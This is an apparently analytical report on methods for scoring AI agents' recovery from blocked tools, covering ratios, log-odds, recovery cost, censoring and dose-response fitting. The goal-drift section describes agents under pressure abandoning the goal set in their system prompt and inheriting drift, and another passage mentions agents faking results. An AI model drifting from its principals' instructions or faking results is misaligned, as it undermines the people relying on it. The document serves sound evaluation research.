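The warning in the prompt also tells the agent to stop and report if it decides that no available approach can complete a step. With this warning, GPT-5.5's recovery rate for open permanent faults rose from about 19% to 86% at level 1. At level 3, where another route existed, the rate fell from 11% to 5%, a small drop that could be due to chance. The model's average over the four levels rose from 29% to 44%, although there is no sign that it got better at finding other routes.

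Leaving out level 1 changes the order of the leading models:

| Model, with the warning | Recovery from open permanent faults, all levels | Levels 2 to 4 only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39% | 43% |
| GLM-5.1 | 39% | 45% |

Gemini leads Claude by 14 points in one column and by about one in the other. GPT-5.5 drops from third to last of the five.

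The second column is the better score for a test of persistence. Tasks with no remaining route are still useful as a control to check that the agent doesn't fake a result, but the experimenter should report stops on these tasks separately. In the invented example, the 20 runs that stopped at the large block would get no credit under either rule, because an 18-call route was still open. It is harder to judge whether stopping there was sensible anyway, which depends partly on what the agent was able to do.

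### Five ways to compare with the baseline

Two hypothetical agents face the same obstacle. Agent A's success rate falls from 90% to 72%, and agent B's from 40% to 30%. The success rate is written *p*₀ for the baseline runs and *p*₁ for the runs with the obstacle.

| Invented example: score | Formula | Agent A | Agent B | Sturdier agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point drop | $p_0 - p_1$ | 18 points | 10 points | B |
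| Ratio | $p_1 / p_0$ | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
| Capped ratio | $\min(p_1/p_0,\ 1)$ | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
| Relative loss | $(p_0 - p_1)/p_0$ | 20% | 25% | A |
| Change in log-odds | $\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$ | −1.25 | −0.44 | B |

The odds of success are the number of successes per failure. Agent A's odds fall from 9 to about 2.6, and agent B's from 0.67 to 0.43. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so halving and doubling the odds change the log-odds by the same amount in opposite directions.

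The scores disagree because each defines equal harm differently. Under the point drop, an obstacle harms two agents equally if it reduces their successes per hundred runs by the same number. Under the ratio, it harms them equally if it causes the same share of their otherwise successful runs to fail. Under log-odds, it harms them equally if it multiplies their odds of success by the same factor, as if every task had become harder by a fixed amount.

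The ratio is best suited to detours. A detour adds steps to a run that was otherwise on course, and the ratio estimates how often the agent completes those steps. Agent A completes them 80% of the time and agent B 75%. Relative loss gives the same information because it is 1 minus the ratio. The ratio can't be interpreted this way if the obstacle also causes some runs to succeed that would otherwise have failed.

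The ratio, though, depends on whether the experimenter counts successes or failures. Agent A's failures nearly triple, from 10% to 28%, while agent B's rise by only a sixth, from 60% to 70%, so a ratio of failure rates would favour B. Comparing log-odds ranks the agents the same way whichever is counted. This makes log-odds attractive for fitting statistical models, but each extra failure greatly lowers the score of an agent that starts at 90% success, which is hard to justify if the question is how often it gets past the block.

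In the running report example, the baseline is 90 successes and the three blocks leave 86, 74 and 45, which gives ratios of 0.96, 0.82 and 0.50. An experimenter should print the counts next to any of these scores, because readers can calculate every other score from the counts but can't recover the counts from a ratio.

### Behavioural momentum

Psychologists who study animal learning had to solve a similar problem. A pigeon may peck quickly at a key under a red light and slowly under a green one, and the psychologist wants to know which habit is harder to disrupt. John Nevin and Randolph Grace, in *Behavioral Momentum and the Law of Effect* (2000), compare a habit to a moving object. The response rate is like its velocity, and its resistance to disruption is like its mass. In its simplest form, the theory gives

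$$\log\frac{B_x}{B_0} = -\frac{x}{m}$$

Here *B*₀ is the response rate before the disruption, *B*ₓ is the rate during it, *x* is the size of the disruption, and *m* is the behavioural mass. The score is the logarithm of the proportion of the baseline rate that remains during the disruption. Suppose feeding the pigeon beforehand cuts its pecking from 100 to 80 a minute under the red light and from 50 to 45 under the green. Pecking under the green light is slower but more resistant, because it stays at 90% of its baseline rate, compared with 80% under the red.

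In real pigeons, a slower response can also be more resistant to disruption. Giving a bird extra free food under one of the lights makes it peck more slowly there, but the pecking then persists better when disrupted. A psychologist who judged the strength of the pecking by its speed would wrongly conclude that the extra food had weakened it.

The natural logarithm of the ratio gives agent A a score of −0.22 and agent B a score of −0.29. This score ranks agents in the same order as the ratio, but repeated losses are added instead of multiplied. If every extra move has a 2% chance of ruining a run, each one lowers the score by about 0.02, whatever the baseline. The score then falls in a straight line as the detour grows, and a steeper line means a less resistant agent.

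The arithmetic psychologists use to measure behavioural momentum carries over to obstacle tests much better than their definition of persistence. Behavioural momentum is the persistence of a response, while an obstacle test measures the persistence of a goal when the old response no longer works. In one common disruption, experimenters stop the food altogether, and a pigeon that keeps pecking at the dead key counts as highly resistant, but an AI agent that keeps calling a dead upload link is failing the obstacle test.

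### Floors, ceilings and caps

No scoring method can make up for a test that is too hard or too easy. A floor effect occurs when an agent rarely succeeds even without the obstacle. If it succeeds in 5% of baseline runs, it can lose at most 5 percentage points, so measuring the drop in points will make it look robust even if the obstacle stops it every time. A ceiling effect occurs when the obstacle is so mild that almost every agent keeps nearly all its successes, and the scores bunch near the top.

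The ToolMaze averages contain a floor effect, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Hiding a temporary fault lowers recovery by 54 points, and hiding a permanent one lowers it by 21. Recovery from open permanent faults starts at only 38%, so it can't fall by 54 points, and the smaller drop doesn't show that hiding a permanent fault matters much less. In relative terms the losses are 66% and 54%, which are much closer. On the log-odds scale they are 2.4 and 1.1, which are again far apart.

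A similar doubt applies to one of the paper's main conclusions. Across six open-weight models, fault-free success rose by 17.9 points with each tenfold increase in size, while recovery rose by only 4.9. Zhu and colleagues infer that recovery is a distinct ability that improves more slowly with scale. They may be right, but the recovery average includes hidden faults, on which most of these models score close to zero, and those scores limit how much the average rises with size. Six models from different families are also weak evidence for a slope.

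Log-odds are also a problem at the extremes, since they are infinite at success rates of 0% and 100%. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of successes and the number of failures before calculating them. With small samples, this arbitrary addition can change the score substantially.

Rabanser and colleagues cap their ratio at 1, so an agent that does better with faults than without gets the same score as one that the faults didn't affect. The cap keeps every score between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to average with other measures, but it also removes random variation above 1. If a harmless fault leaves the true ratio at 1, about half of the measured ratios will be above 1 by chance and half below. The cap lowers only the high ones, so the average falls below 1.

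The bias is larger for weaker agents, whose ratios are noisier. Suppose an obstacle has no effect, and each agent gets 100 baseline runs and 100 blocked runs. The capped ratio will average about 0.98 for an agent with a 90% success rate and about 0.93 for an agent with a 40% success rate. A reader could easily mistake that gap for a difference in robustness.

Capping also produces ties. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, a results page for a set of general-assistant tasks, lists twelve agents. Four have a fault score of 1.00, with accuracies ranging from 30% to 72%. The score can't distinguish an agent unaffected by the faults from one that happened to do better with them. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the ceiling effects and that their normalisation is one choice among several. A simple fix is to publish the uncapped ratio with an interval around it.

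### Ratios built on small baselines

A ratio inherits the noise of both its parts. If the runs are independent, the standard error of its natural logarithm is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{n_0\,p_0} + \frac{1-p_1}{n_1\,p_1}}$$

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of baseline and blocked runs. With 100 of each, agent A's ratio of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.92. Agent B's ratio of 0.75 has one of about 0.51 to 1.10. So the experiment doesn't show that A is sturdier than B, or even that the obstacle hurt B. With only 25 baseline runs, B's interval widens to about 0.43 to 1.32.

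The baseline needs more runs than any single obstacle size because every ratio uses it. If the measured baseline is too high by chance, the agent looks fragile at every obstacle size, and the error isn't visible in the resulting curve, which is still smooth.

*AgentPerturb*, released in October 2026, best illustrates both the value and the danger of relative loss. Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. They ran each task once in its clean form and once with each of 12 edits. Each edit removed, added or falsified information in one part of what the agent was given. They chose relative loss so that a model with a low clean score would not look robust merely because it had little to lose.

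On APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0, a relative loss of 21.8%. On Toolathlon, where agents work across ordinary software applications, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4, a relative loss of 26.4%. Toolathlon had the larger relative loss even though its drop in points was less than half that of APEX-Agents.

Equal clean scores concealed large differences. Here are four of the models on APEX-Agents:

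| Model | Clean score | Score with edits | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score of all ten models and the largest loss. Differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of formula, because the models in each of these pairs rank in the same order on every score in the earlier table. But the clean scores come from one run of 25 tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

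The Toolathlon percentages are even less reliable because the clean scores come from only 25 tasks, and the 300 runs with edits don't make those scores more precise. Qwen3.8-Max completed 3 clean tasks (12%) and scored 7.1% with edits, a loss of 41%. GLM-5.2 completed 4 clean tasks and also scored 7.1% with edits, a loss of 56%. Xu and colleagues call GLM-5.2 the least robust model on this benchmark, but its results differ from Qwen3.8-Max's by only one clean task. If Qwen3.8-Max had completed 2 clean tasks instead of 3, its loss would have been 11%.

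The average loss also depends on how it is calculated. The 26.4% loss comes from the ten models' average scores, so models with high clean scores count for more. Averaging each model's percentage loss gives 29.9%. Either figure is defensible if the experimenter says how it was calculated.

A smaller edit can lower success more than a larger one. For Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5. Each figure comes from only 19 edited tasks, so the net losses were four tasks and one task. Still, the result fits the pattern for hidden faults in ToolMaze, because a false description produces no error message.

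Xu and colleagues also read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an edited task after passing the clean one. Of these, 27 contained no remark that anything might be wrong. The most common mistake, in 13 runs, was accepting a false value and carrying it through to the answer. The agent abandoned the task in only one run. Some of the 30 failures may be due to chance, since each task had only one clean run. But if the pattern holds, a success score can fall by nearly half even when the agent almost never gives up.

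### Outcomes that are amounts

Some goals are a matter of degree and are never finished. If an agent is told to keep a fund's emissions low, for example, the experimenter needs to score how much of its effort still serves that goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated trading firm. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimising emissions. Emails and news stories then pressed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit. This is a temptation rather than a blocked route, but the scoring works for both. The researchers divided the stocks into those that served the original goal and those that served its rival, then calculated the share of the available budget that the agent put into the first group over the whole evaluation:

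$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here *φ*b is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a baseline run without pressure, and *φ*e is the share with pressure. Goal drift is *φ*b minus *φ*e, or zero if the share rises under pressure. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal normally and 60% under pressure, its goal drift is 0.2.

Arike and colleagues calculated a score for each of 20 random seeds, then averaged the scores. Because each score has a floor of zero, this order creates the same bias as Rabanser's cap. If the difference between paired runs varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent with no real drift will score about 0.04 on average. Adding more seeds makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Averaging the signed differences before applying the floor would remove most of the bias.

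It can't account for the main results, which were much larger. With the goal stated plainly, four models from 2024 had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when told to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced drift in every case.

A follow-up used a different score. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, looked at the agent's position at each time step *t*:

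$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{aligned}_t - \text{misaligned}_t}{\text{total budget}_t}$$

An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1. The score measures the agent's current position, so an agent that strays and then corrects itself can get back to 0. The cumulative score of Arike and colleagues would still reflect the lapse. The current position is the natural main measure for a test of recovery, and the cumulative score can show how much the agent strayed along the way.

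Menon and colleagues don't subtract a baseline, so an agent that would put 20% of its money in the wrong stocks even without pressure still scores 0.2. They can't separate the effect of the pressure from what the agent would do anyway unless they also report runs without pressure.

Every newer model tested showed zero or near-zero drift for 30 steps under the original kind of pressure, while GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers removed this ceiling effect in persistence with a bigger perturbation, in which each model took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to continue the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The finer differences are uncertain because each experiment used only 10 seeds and most models varied a lot between them.

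In another experiment, the agent had to pursue low emissions and later switch to profit. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini in the longest version, most put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old green ones. A score based only on new purchases would have shown full recovery and missed the drift that appeared in the score based on current holdings. Arike and colleagues therefore score inaction separately, as the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks minus the same share in the baseline run.

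Part of the apparent drift came from the instructions. When Menon and colleagues explicitly told the agent to use its entire budget, including stocks it already held, GPT-5-mini went from partial drift to following the goal consistently, while the other models changed little.

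## Scoring the cost of recovery in steps, tokens and time

A success score is the same for an agent that gets past an obstacle in 18 calls and one that needs 60. Recovery cost distinguishes them by measuring the steps, tokens, money or time an agent uses between first meeting the obstacle and reaching the outcome. The result depends heavily on when measurement starts and stops, and on how the experimenter handles runs that never finish.

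### When the clock starts and stops

In the invented report task, the large block lengthens the route from 6 calls to 18. Suppose the upload tool is broken from the start and the agent gets the error message on its third call, so at least 15 calls remain. The agent retries the upload three times, starts requesting approvals on call 7, wastes two more calls later and finishes on call 23. The last column below is the share of counted calls that were unnecessary.

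| Invented example: what the clock covers | Calls counted | Fewest possible | Share wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run to the goal | 23 | 18 | 0.22 |
| Error message to the goal | 20 | 15 | 0.25 |
| First call on another route to the goal | 17 | 15 | 0.12 |
| Error message to the first call on another route | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

One run can therefore score anywhere from 0.12 to 0.75. Starting the clock when the agent changes course is the worst choice for a persistence test, because it leaves out the three useless retries. Zhu and colleagues start the clock at the first faulty response and stop it when the agent completes the task, as in the second row. An experimenter can read both moments from the log without guessing what the agent had noticed.

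When to start the clock matters even more if a fault is hidden. *MTTR-A* (Barak Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery, an engineering measure, to teams of agents. Its formal definition starts the clock when the system detects the fault, so if an agent worked with false data for forty calls before noticing, that delay would not count towards its recovery time. Yet the paper also divides recovery time into detecting, deciding and acting, which only makes sense if the clock starts before detection. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which tests language-model agents on industrial control, lets the clock start at either point.

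In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven models from 2025. In half the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half the runs had passed the point after which the annotators saw no recovery, but only by about step 16 had half shown any outward sign of trouble. A recovery timer started at the first outward sign would therefore often start too late for the agent to recover. These were the agents' own mistakes, which annotators located with hindsight, so the delays for injected faults may differ.

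Recovery time can also be measured to either of two points, when the agent resumes correct execution or when it reaches its goal. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) uses the first, which suits a service that has to stay up. For an agent with an achievement goal, the second is the better main measure, because the agent can get back on a workable route and still fail. Time to a workable route is still useful as a second figure, since it shows how long the agent kept trying the route that had failed.

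Even "goal reached" is ambiguous, because the report might be in the folder by call 18 while the agent spends five more calls checking it. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommended judging a robot only when it signals that it has finished, because a robot that passes through the goal may not have detected that it arrived. The same rule works for tool-using agents. The final checks then count toward the steps, tokens and time used, which is fair if the user has to wait for them.

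### Separating the detour from waste

An agent that takes 20 calls after the large block has spent 17 more than the 3 that the original route still needed. But 12 of those 17 were unavoidable. In symbols:

$$c - b = (c^* - b) + (c - c^*)$$

Here *c* is the number of calls the agent makes after the block, *b* is the fewest it would still have needed without the block, and *c*\* is the fewest it needs with the block. The first bracket is the number of extra calls the detour requires, and the second is the number the agent wastes. With the small block, *c*\* is 5, so an agent that makes 10 calls wastes the same 5 calls but is only 7 above the original route.

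The steps, tokens and time an agent uses beyond what the original route required are still worth reporting to whoever pays for them. They are a poor measure of the agent, though, because they mostly reflect the size of the obstacle.

Measuring recovery against the agent's actual baseline instead of the shortest original route has another problem, because agents also waste calls when nothing is wrong. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) compares the number of calls agents make after a change with the number an efficient strategy needs to trace what changed. In one analysis of 19 paired runs per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 20.7 calls on task 2 after the change, which was 8 above its baseline and 11 above the efficient strategy. On task 4 it averaged 19.1 calls, 12 above its baseline and 10 above the efficient strategy. The two measures rank the tasks differently because the model had already used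 12.6 calls on task 2 when nothing had changed.

Comparing an agent's calls with a reference strategy measures waste only if the reference is efficient. On task 1, the benchmark's reference was 48 calls, and Gemini averaged 32. This analysis favoured the model by not counting calls that returned ordinary errors, such as a missing file. Still, a ratio of Gemini's calls to the reference below 1 shows that the reference was not the minimum for the calls being counted, so the waste on that task is unknown.

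### Path-length weighting

Zhu and colleagues combine waste and failure in one score for each run:

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{c^*}{\max(c,\ c^*)} & \text{if the run succeeds} \\ 1 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

A perfect recovery has a cost of 0. If an agent finds a shorter route than the experimenters did, the maximum in the denominator keeps the cost from going negative, but it also hides the fact that their list of routes missed the shorter one.

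For the large block, *c*\* is 15:

| Invented example | Calls after the block | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, succeeds | 15 | 0 |
| Run 2, succeeds | 20 | 0.25 |
| Run 3, succeeds | 30 | 0.50 |
| Run 4, fails | any number | 1 |

The mean cost is 0.44 over all four runs and 0.25 over the three successes. If a fifth run that never met the fault is added, the published formula assigns it a cost of 0 and divides by all five runs, so the mean cost falls from 0.44 to 0.35 even though no agent recovered any better.

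This can badly distort a comparison. On the ToolMaze tasks with wrong data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the fault in 94 of 100 runs and Qwen3.5-397B in 61. If both models failed every time they met the fault, Qwen's average cost could not exceed 0.61, while Claude's could reach 0.94. Dividing the total cost by the number of runs that met the fault removes Qwen's advantage.

The formula descends from success weighted by path length, or SPL, which Anderson and colleagues proposed for robots finding their way through buildings:

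$$\text{SPL} = \text{average over all runs of } \left( S \times \frac{\ell}{\max(\ell,\ p)} \right)$$

*S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest path and *p* is the length of the path taken. If every run is exposed and the path starts at the block, the average ToolMaze cost is 1 minus SPL. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls SPL a key metric.

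The main weakness of SPL (success weighted by path length) for testing persistence is that it can give the same score to a robot that gives up and one that keeps going. In Anderson and colleagues' examples, a robot that takes the perfect path half the time and fails the other half has an SPL of 0.5, as does a robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary. The second robot is persistent but inefficient, while the first may give up when it fails.

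The average recovery cost in ToolMaze can't show whether agents wasted many tool calls, because each exposed failure scores 1 however few calls it used. With hidden permanent faults, the average exceeds 0.7, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of many unnecessary calls. But even the best model completed only 34% of those tasks, so failures alone could account for most or all of that 0.7.

Another fault matters specifically for graded obstacles. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns that path-length weighting judges short routes more strictly than long ones, so scores aren't comparable when the shortest routes differ in length. A graded test makes them differ on purpose. Here is an agent that always wastes exactly 5 calls:

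| Invented example | Fewest calls after the block | Calls used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small block | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Medium block | 9 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Large block | 15 | 20 | 0.25 |

The agent's recovery appears to improve as the obstacle grows. Reporting the success rate and the number of wasted calls separately for each obstacle size avoids this problem and distinguishes failing from wasting calls.

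### Runs that never finish

The number of wasted calls has a clear meaning only when the agent reaches the goal, but leaving out the other runs makes agents that quit hard tasks look better. Suppose five tasks each need 16 calls after the block and five harder ones each need 34. An agent that completes all ten averages 25 calls, while one that completes only the easier five averages 16 and looks much more efficient. *ScrambleToolBench* leaves early exits out of its comparison, so its ratios apply only to runs in which the model kept going.

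Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends before every patient has relapsed. In a censored run, the agent stopped before recovering, so the experimenter knows only that recovery would have taken longer than some number of steps. *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation* (2025) gives the example of a leukaemia patient still in remission at the end of a study. The usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of cases in which the event has not yet happened:

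$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

At each time *t*ⱼ when at least one run recovers, *d*ⱼ is the number of runs that recover and *n*ⱼ is the number still under observation just before *t*ⱼ. The term "survival" can be confusing here because the surviving runs are the ones that have not recovered.

In an invented example, ten runs with the large block each have a limit of 30 calls after the error message. Six runs recover, after 15, 16, 18, 20, 20 and 24 calls. A server outage ends one run after 17 calls. One agent gives up after 8 calls, and two are still working at the limit.

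```
Call   Runs followed   Recoveries   Share not yet recovered
  0         10             0        1.00  ####################
 15         10             1        0.90  ##################
 16          9             1        0.80  ################
 18          7             1        0.69  ##############
 20          6             2        0.46  #########
 24          4             1        0.34  #######
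 30          3             0        0.34  #######
```

The outage run counts until call 17 and then drops out, which is why the number of runs being followed falls from 9 to 7 between calls 16 and 18. The area under the curve up to the 30-call limit is the restricted mean, the average number of calls an agent spends unrecovered within that limit. It is 22.8, compared with 18.8 for the six successes alone. If no run drops out early, the restricted mean is the ordinary average with every unrecovered run entered as 30.

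The run that gave up stays in the count until call 30 because the Kaplan-Meier method requires censoring to be unrelated to how long the event would have taken. An outage or a limit fixed in advance usually meets this requirement, but giving up does not, because agents are likely to quit when they are doing badly. Censoring the run at call 8 would treat it as having the same prospects as the others and would lower the restricted mean to 21.9. The error would be larger if more runs gave up.

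In *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026) proved a result about programs that raise an alarm when a stream of data changes, and it also applies to recovery costs. Averaging only the alarms raised before the data run out underestimates the delay. The area under the Kaplan-Meier curve also underestimates it, because it leaves out what happens after the cut-off, but this cut-off error is never larger than the error from averaging only completed cases.

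Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied these curves to language models. In 84,540 runs with eight small or older models, an agent could take a reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. The event was giving in, so a higher curve was better. About 82% of runs held out to the end, and 6% gave in at the first step, more than a third of all the runs that gave in. An overall failure rate would not have shown that early cluster. Their summary lists a median time of 17 steps, which can't be the median over all runs if 82% lasted to the end. Likewise, a median recovery time exists only if at least half the runs recover.

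### Failures made by the limit

A tight step limit can also put the goal out of reach. In the invented report task, a limit of 1.5 times the original route allows 9 calls. The small block's 8-call route fits within that limit, but the routes of 12 and 18 calls don't. Any agent's success would drop to zero at the medium block, and the curve would show a breaking point that the experimenter had built into the test.

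ToolMaze, as published, avoids this with a limit of 25 steps for tasks whose fault-free routes take 5 to 15 calls. However, the shortest task leaves about 20 spare steps and the longest about 10, so agents have less room for error on the tasks where they are likely to make more mistakes.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs, 18 of which ended because they reached the step cap. The researchers selected runs by category, so this proportion is not an estimate of how common such endings are. A higher cap would not necessarily have rescued those 18 runs. Across all 47, the decisive step came at a median of only 28% of the way through, so a run may have been beyond recovery long before the cap ended it.

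The simplest solution is to set the same generous limit at every obstacle size. If the agent isn't told about the limit, the experimenter can use a run capped at 60 calls to see what would have happened with a cap of 30, by ignoring everything after call 30. The experimenter should also record whether the agent or the harness ended each run.

### Power and efficiency

Leaf and colleagues turn the share of runs that have succeeded by each moment into two measures for achievement goals. Power is the highest probability of success that the agent reaches by a given time. Efficiency depends on how soon that probability reaches a chosen threshold *θ*:

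$$F = \frac{T_{\max} - t_{\text{sat}}}{T_{\max}}$$

*T*max is the time limit, and *t*sat is the earliest time at which the probability of success is at least *θ*. If the probability never reaches *θ*, *t*sat equals *T*max and efficiency is 0, so failures stay in the calculation.

Both measures can be calculated from the curve above by subtracting the share of runs that have not recovered from 100%. About 66% of the invented runs have recovered by the limit of 30 calls, so power is 0.66. The share passes 50% at call 20, so efficiency at a 50% threshold is (30 − 20)/30, or 33%. Efficiency is 20% at a 60% threshold and 0 at a 70% threshold. Doubling the limit to 60 calls would raise efficiency at the 50% threshold from 33% to 67% without any agent working faster, so efficiencies are comparable only under the same limit.

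In Leaf and colleagues' maze, the limit is 49 moves, the length of a path that touches every square. The exploring algorithm takes 31 moves in its worst solvable case, for a worst-case efficiency of 37%. The planner scores 0 because it never gets out in one solvable case. Averaged over all seven solvable cases, though, the planner is more efficient for any threshold below about 0.85. This cutoff reflects the planner's success rate of six in seven, or 0.86. The planner is therefore the better choice when an agent needs to succeed four times in five, and the explorer is better when it needs to succeed nine times in ten.

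The third measure, dominance, needs no threshold. One algorithm dominates another if its probability of success is at least as high at every moment. In the maze, neither algorithm dominates the other, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve of success probability over time.

### Calls, tokens, money and seconds

Tool calls are easy to count and to compare with a best route, but the count leaves out everything the agent does between calls. In robotics, *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) similarly points out that path length ignores pauses and turning on the spot.

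In Gupta's figures for the middle fault level, the simpler agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and made 1.2 extra tool calls per fault. Agents that also review their own failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and made 1.8 extra calls. With so few faults, the gap in recovery rates could be due to chance. A retry takes at least one call, so the simpler agents were close to the minimum for faults that a retry can fix. Reviewing uses tokens but no tool calls, so the gap of 0.6 calls probably understates the difference in cost.

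Token counts include the model's reasoning, but they grow faster than the number of steps because the model re-reads the conversation at every step. If each step adds 500 tokens, the model reads 10,500 tokens over 6 steps and 85,500 over 18, about eight times as many tokens for three times as many steps. Providers usually cache text that the model has already processed and charge less to reuse it. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), cached text made up 91% to 94% of the input, and whether it was counted changed which way of recovering from a late failure appeared to use fewer tokens.

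The same paper compares starting over with resuming from the point of failure. Let *E* be the energy needed to start over and *S* the energy already spent. Resuming should need only *E* − *S*, but in practice it needs some extra amount, Δ. If both are equally likely to succeed, starting over is cheaper when

$$E < E - S + \Delta, \quad \text{that is, when } S < \Delta$$

The timings fit this pattern. Restarting was faster after early failures, taking 20.3 seconds per successful goal compared with 25.9 for resuming, but resuming was faster after late failures, taking 21.3 seconds compared with 27.7 for restarting. An experimenter who computes the best remaining route should therefore include restarting as an option, and an agent that abandons half-finished work may be recovering sensibly.

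Clock time matters most to a waiting user, but it also reflects server load and ordinary variation between runs. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed a single model call by one second. The run took about one second longer in a small demonstration system, but an average of 48 seconds longer, with a median of 14, in ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents. ChatDev's runs probably differ in length by many seconds even without the delay, in which case dividing the extra time by the one-second delay mostly measures noise. The pause could conceivably have disrupted the agents' coordination enough to add that much time, but this seems less likely.

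The dollar cost of recovery depends on model prices, so it is useful to a buyer but a poor measure of persistence. Gupta found that GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for nearly the same success rate. An agent on the cheaper model could therefore waste half its calls and still cost about a fortieth as much.

A few very long runs can dominate the mean, whatever the unit. If ten runs each used 100,000 tokens and one of them grew to 830,000, the mean would rise by 73% to 173,000, while the median would stay at 100,000. Xu and colleagues measured tokens for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, and found a similar pattern. With edited inputs, the mean number of tokens per successful run rose by 73%, while the median hardly changed. The number of successes per million tokens, with failed runs included in the token count, fell by 44%.

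The type of edit mattered too. Rewriting a tool's description added about 98,000 tokens to the average successful run, while removing a tool added about 12,000. In one run with misleading notes about the tools, the agent guessed at argument formats until a call worked at step 6, compared with step 2 for the same model with clean inputs. That run ended in a wrong answer for an unrelated reason, so its success score doesn't reflect the guessing.

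The evidence that edits cause these long runs is weaker than the 73% suggests. On APEX-Agents, for example, the clean average comes from 16 successful runs. If 3% of successful runs became long loops even without an edit, a sample of 16 would contain none of them 61% of the time, so the clean average would usually be too low. Xu and colleagues also divided the input tokens of each edited run by those of its clean counterpart. For edits that inserted false information, the average ratio was about 2, but the standard deviation was near 6 across 93 pairs. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.2, which includes 1, the ratio for no change in tokens. Running each clean task as many times as its edited versions would show whether the loops come from recovering from the edits or occasionally happen anyway.

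## Fitting a curve to success at each obstacle size

In the invented report task, the agent succeeded in 90, 86, 74 and 45 of 100 runs with detours of 0, 2, 6 and 12 calls, respectively. Pharmacologists summarise such results with a dose-response curve, a smooth line through the average response at each dose. They often reduce the curve to one number, the half-effect dose or ED50, which is the dose at which the effect reaches half of a stated scale. For an agent, this would be the detour length that halves its successes. The number is easy to misuse because "half" can refer to several things and a few dozen runs give only a poor estimate of it.

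### The four parts of the curve

Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe log-logistic curves as by far the most widely used. The version with four parameters is

$$f(x) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + (x/e)^b}$$

where *x* is the dose, here the detour cost, and *f*(*x*) is the expected success rate. For an agent, the parameters have these meanings:

- *d*, the ceiling, is the success rate with no obstacle.
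- *c*, the floor, is the rate at which success levels off however large the obstacle gets. It will be above zero if some runs find a shortcut that the experimenter missed, or if the grader passes unfinished work. It is unrelated to the stochastic floor.
- *e*, the midpoint, is the detour at which success is halfway between the ceiling and the floor.
- *b* is the steepness. A low value means that success declines gradually, and a high one means that the agent copes up to some limit and then mostly fails.

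A curve with a ceiling of 90%, a floor of 0%, a midpoint of 12 calls and a steepness of 2.2 fits the invented data well. At this steepness, doubling the detour multiplies the ratio of lost to remaining successes by 2^2.2, or about 4.6. The ratio rises from 0.22 at 6 calls (16 successes lost, 74 kept) to 1 at 12 calls (45 lost, 45 kept).

A quite different curve fits almost as well:

| Invented example: success at each detour cost | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 (not tested) |
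|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 90% | 86% | 74% | 45% | |
| Curve with a floor of 0% and a midpoint of 12.0 | 90% | 88% | 74% | 45% | 16% |
| Curve with a floor of 30% and a midpoint of 8.4 | 90% | 89% | 74% | 45% | 32% |

Success was still falling at the largest detour, so these runs can't show where it would level off.

### Half of what?

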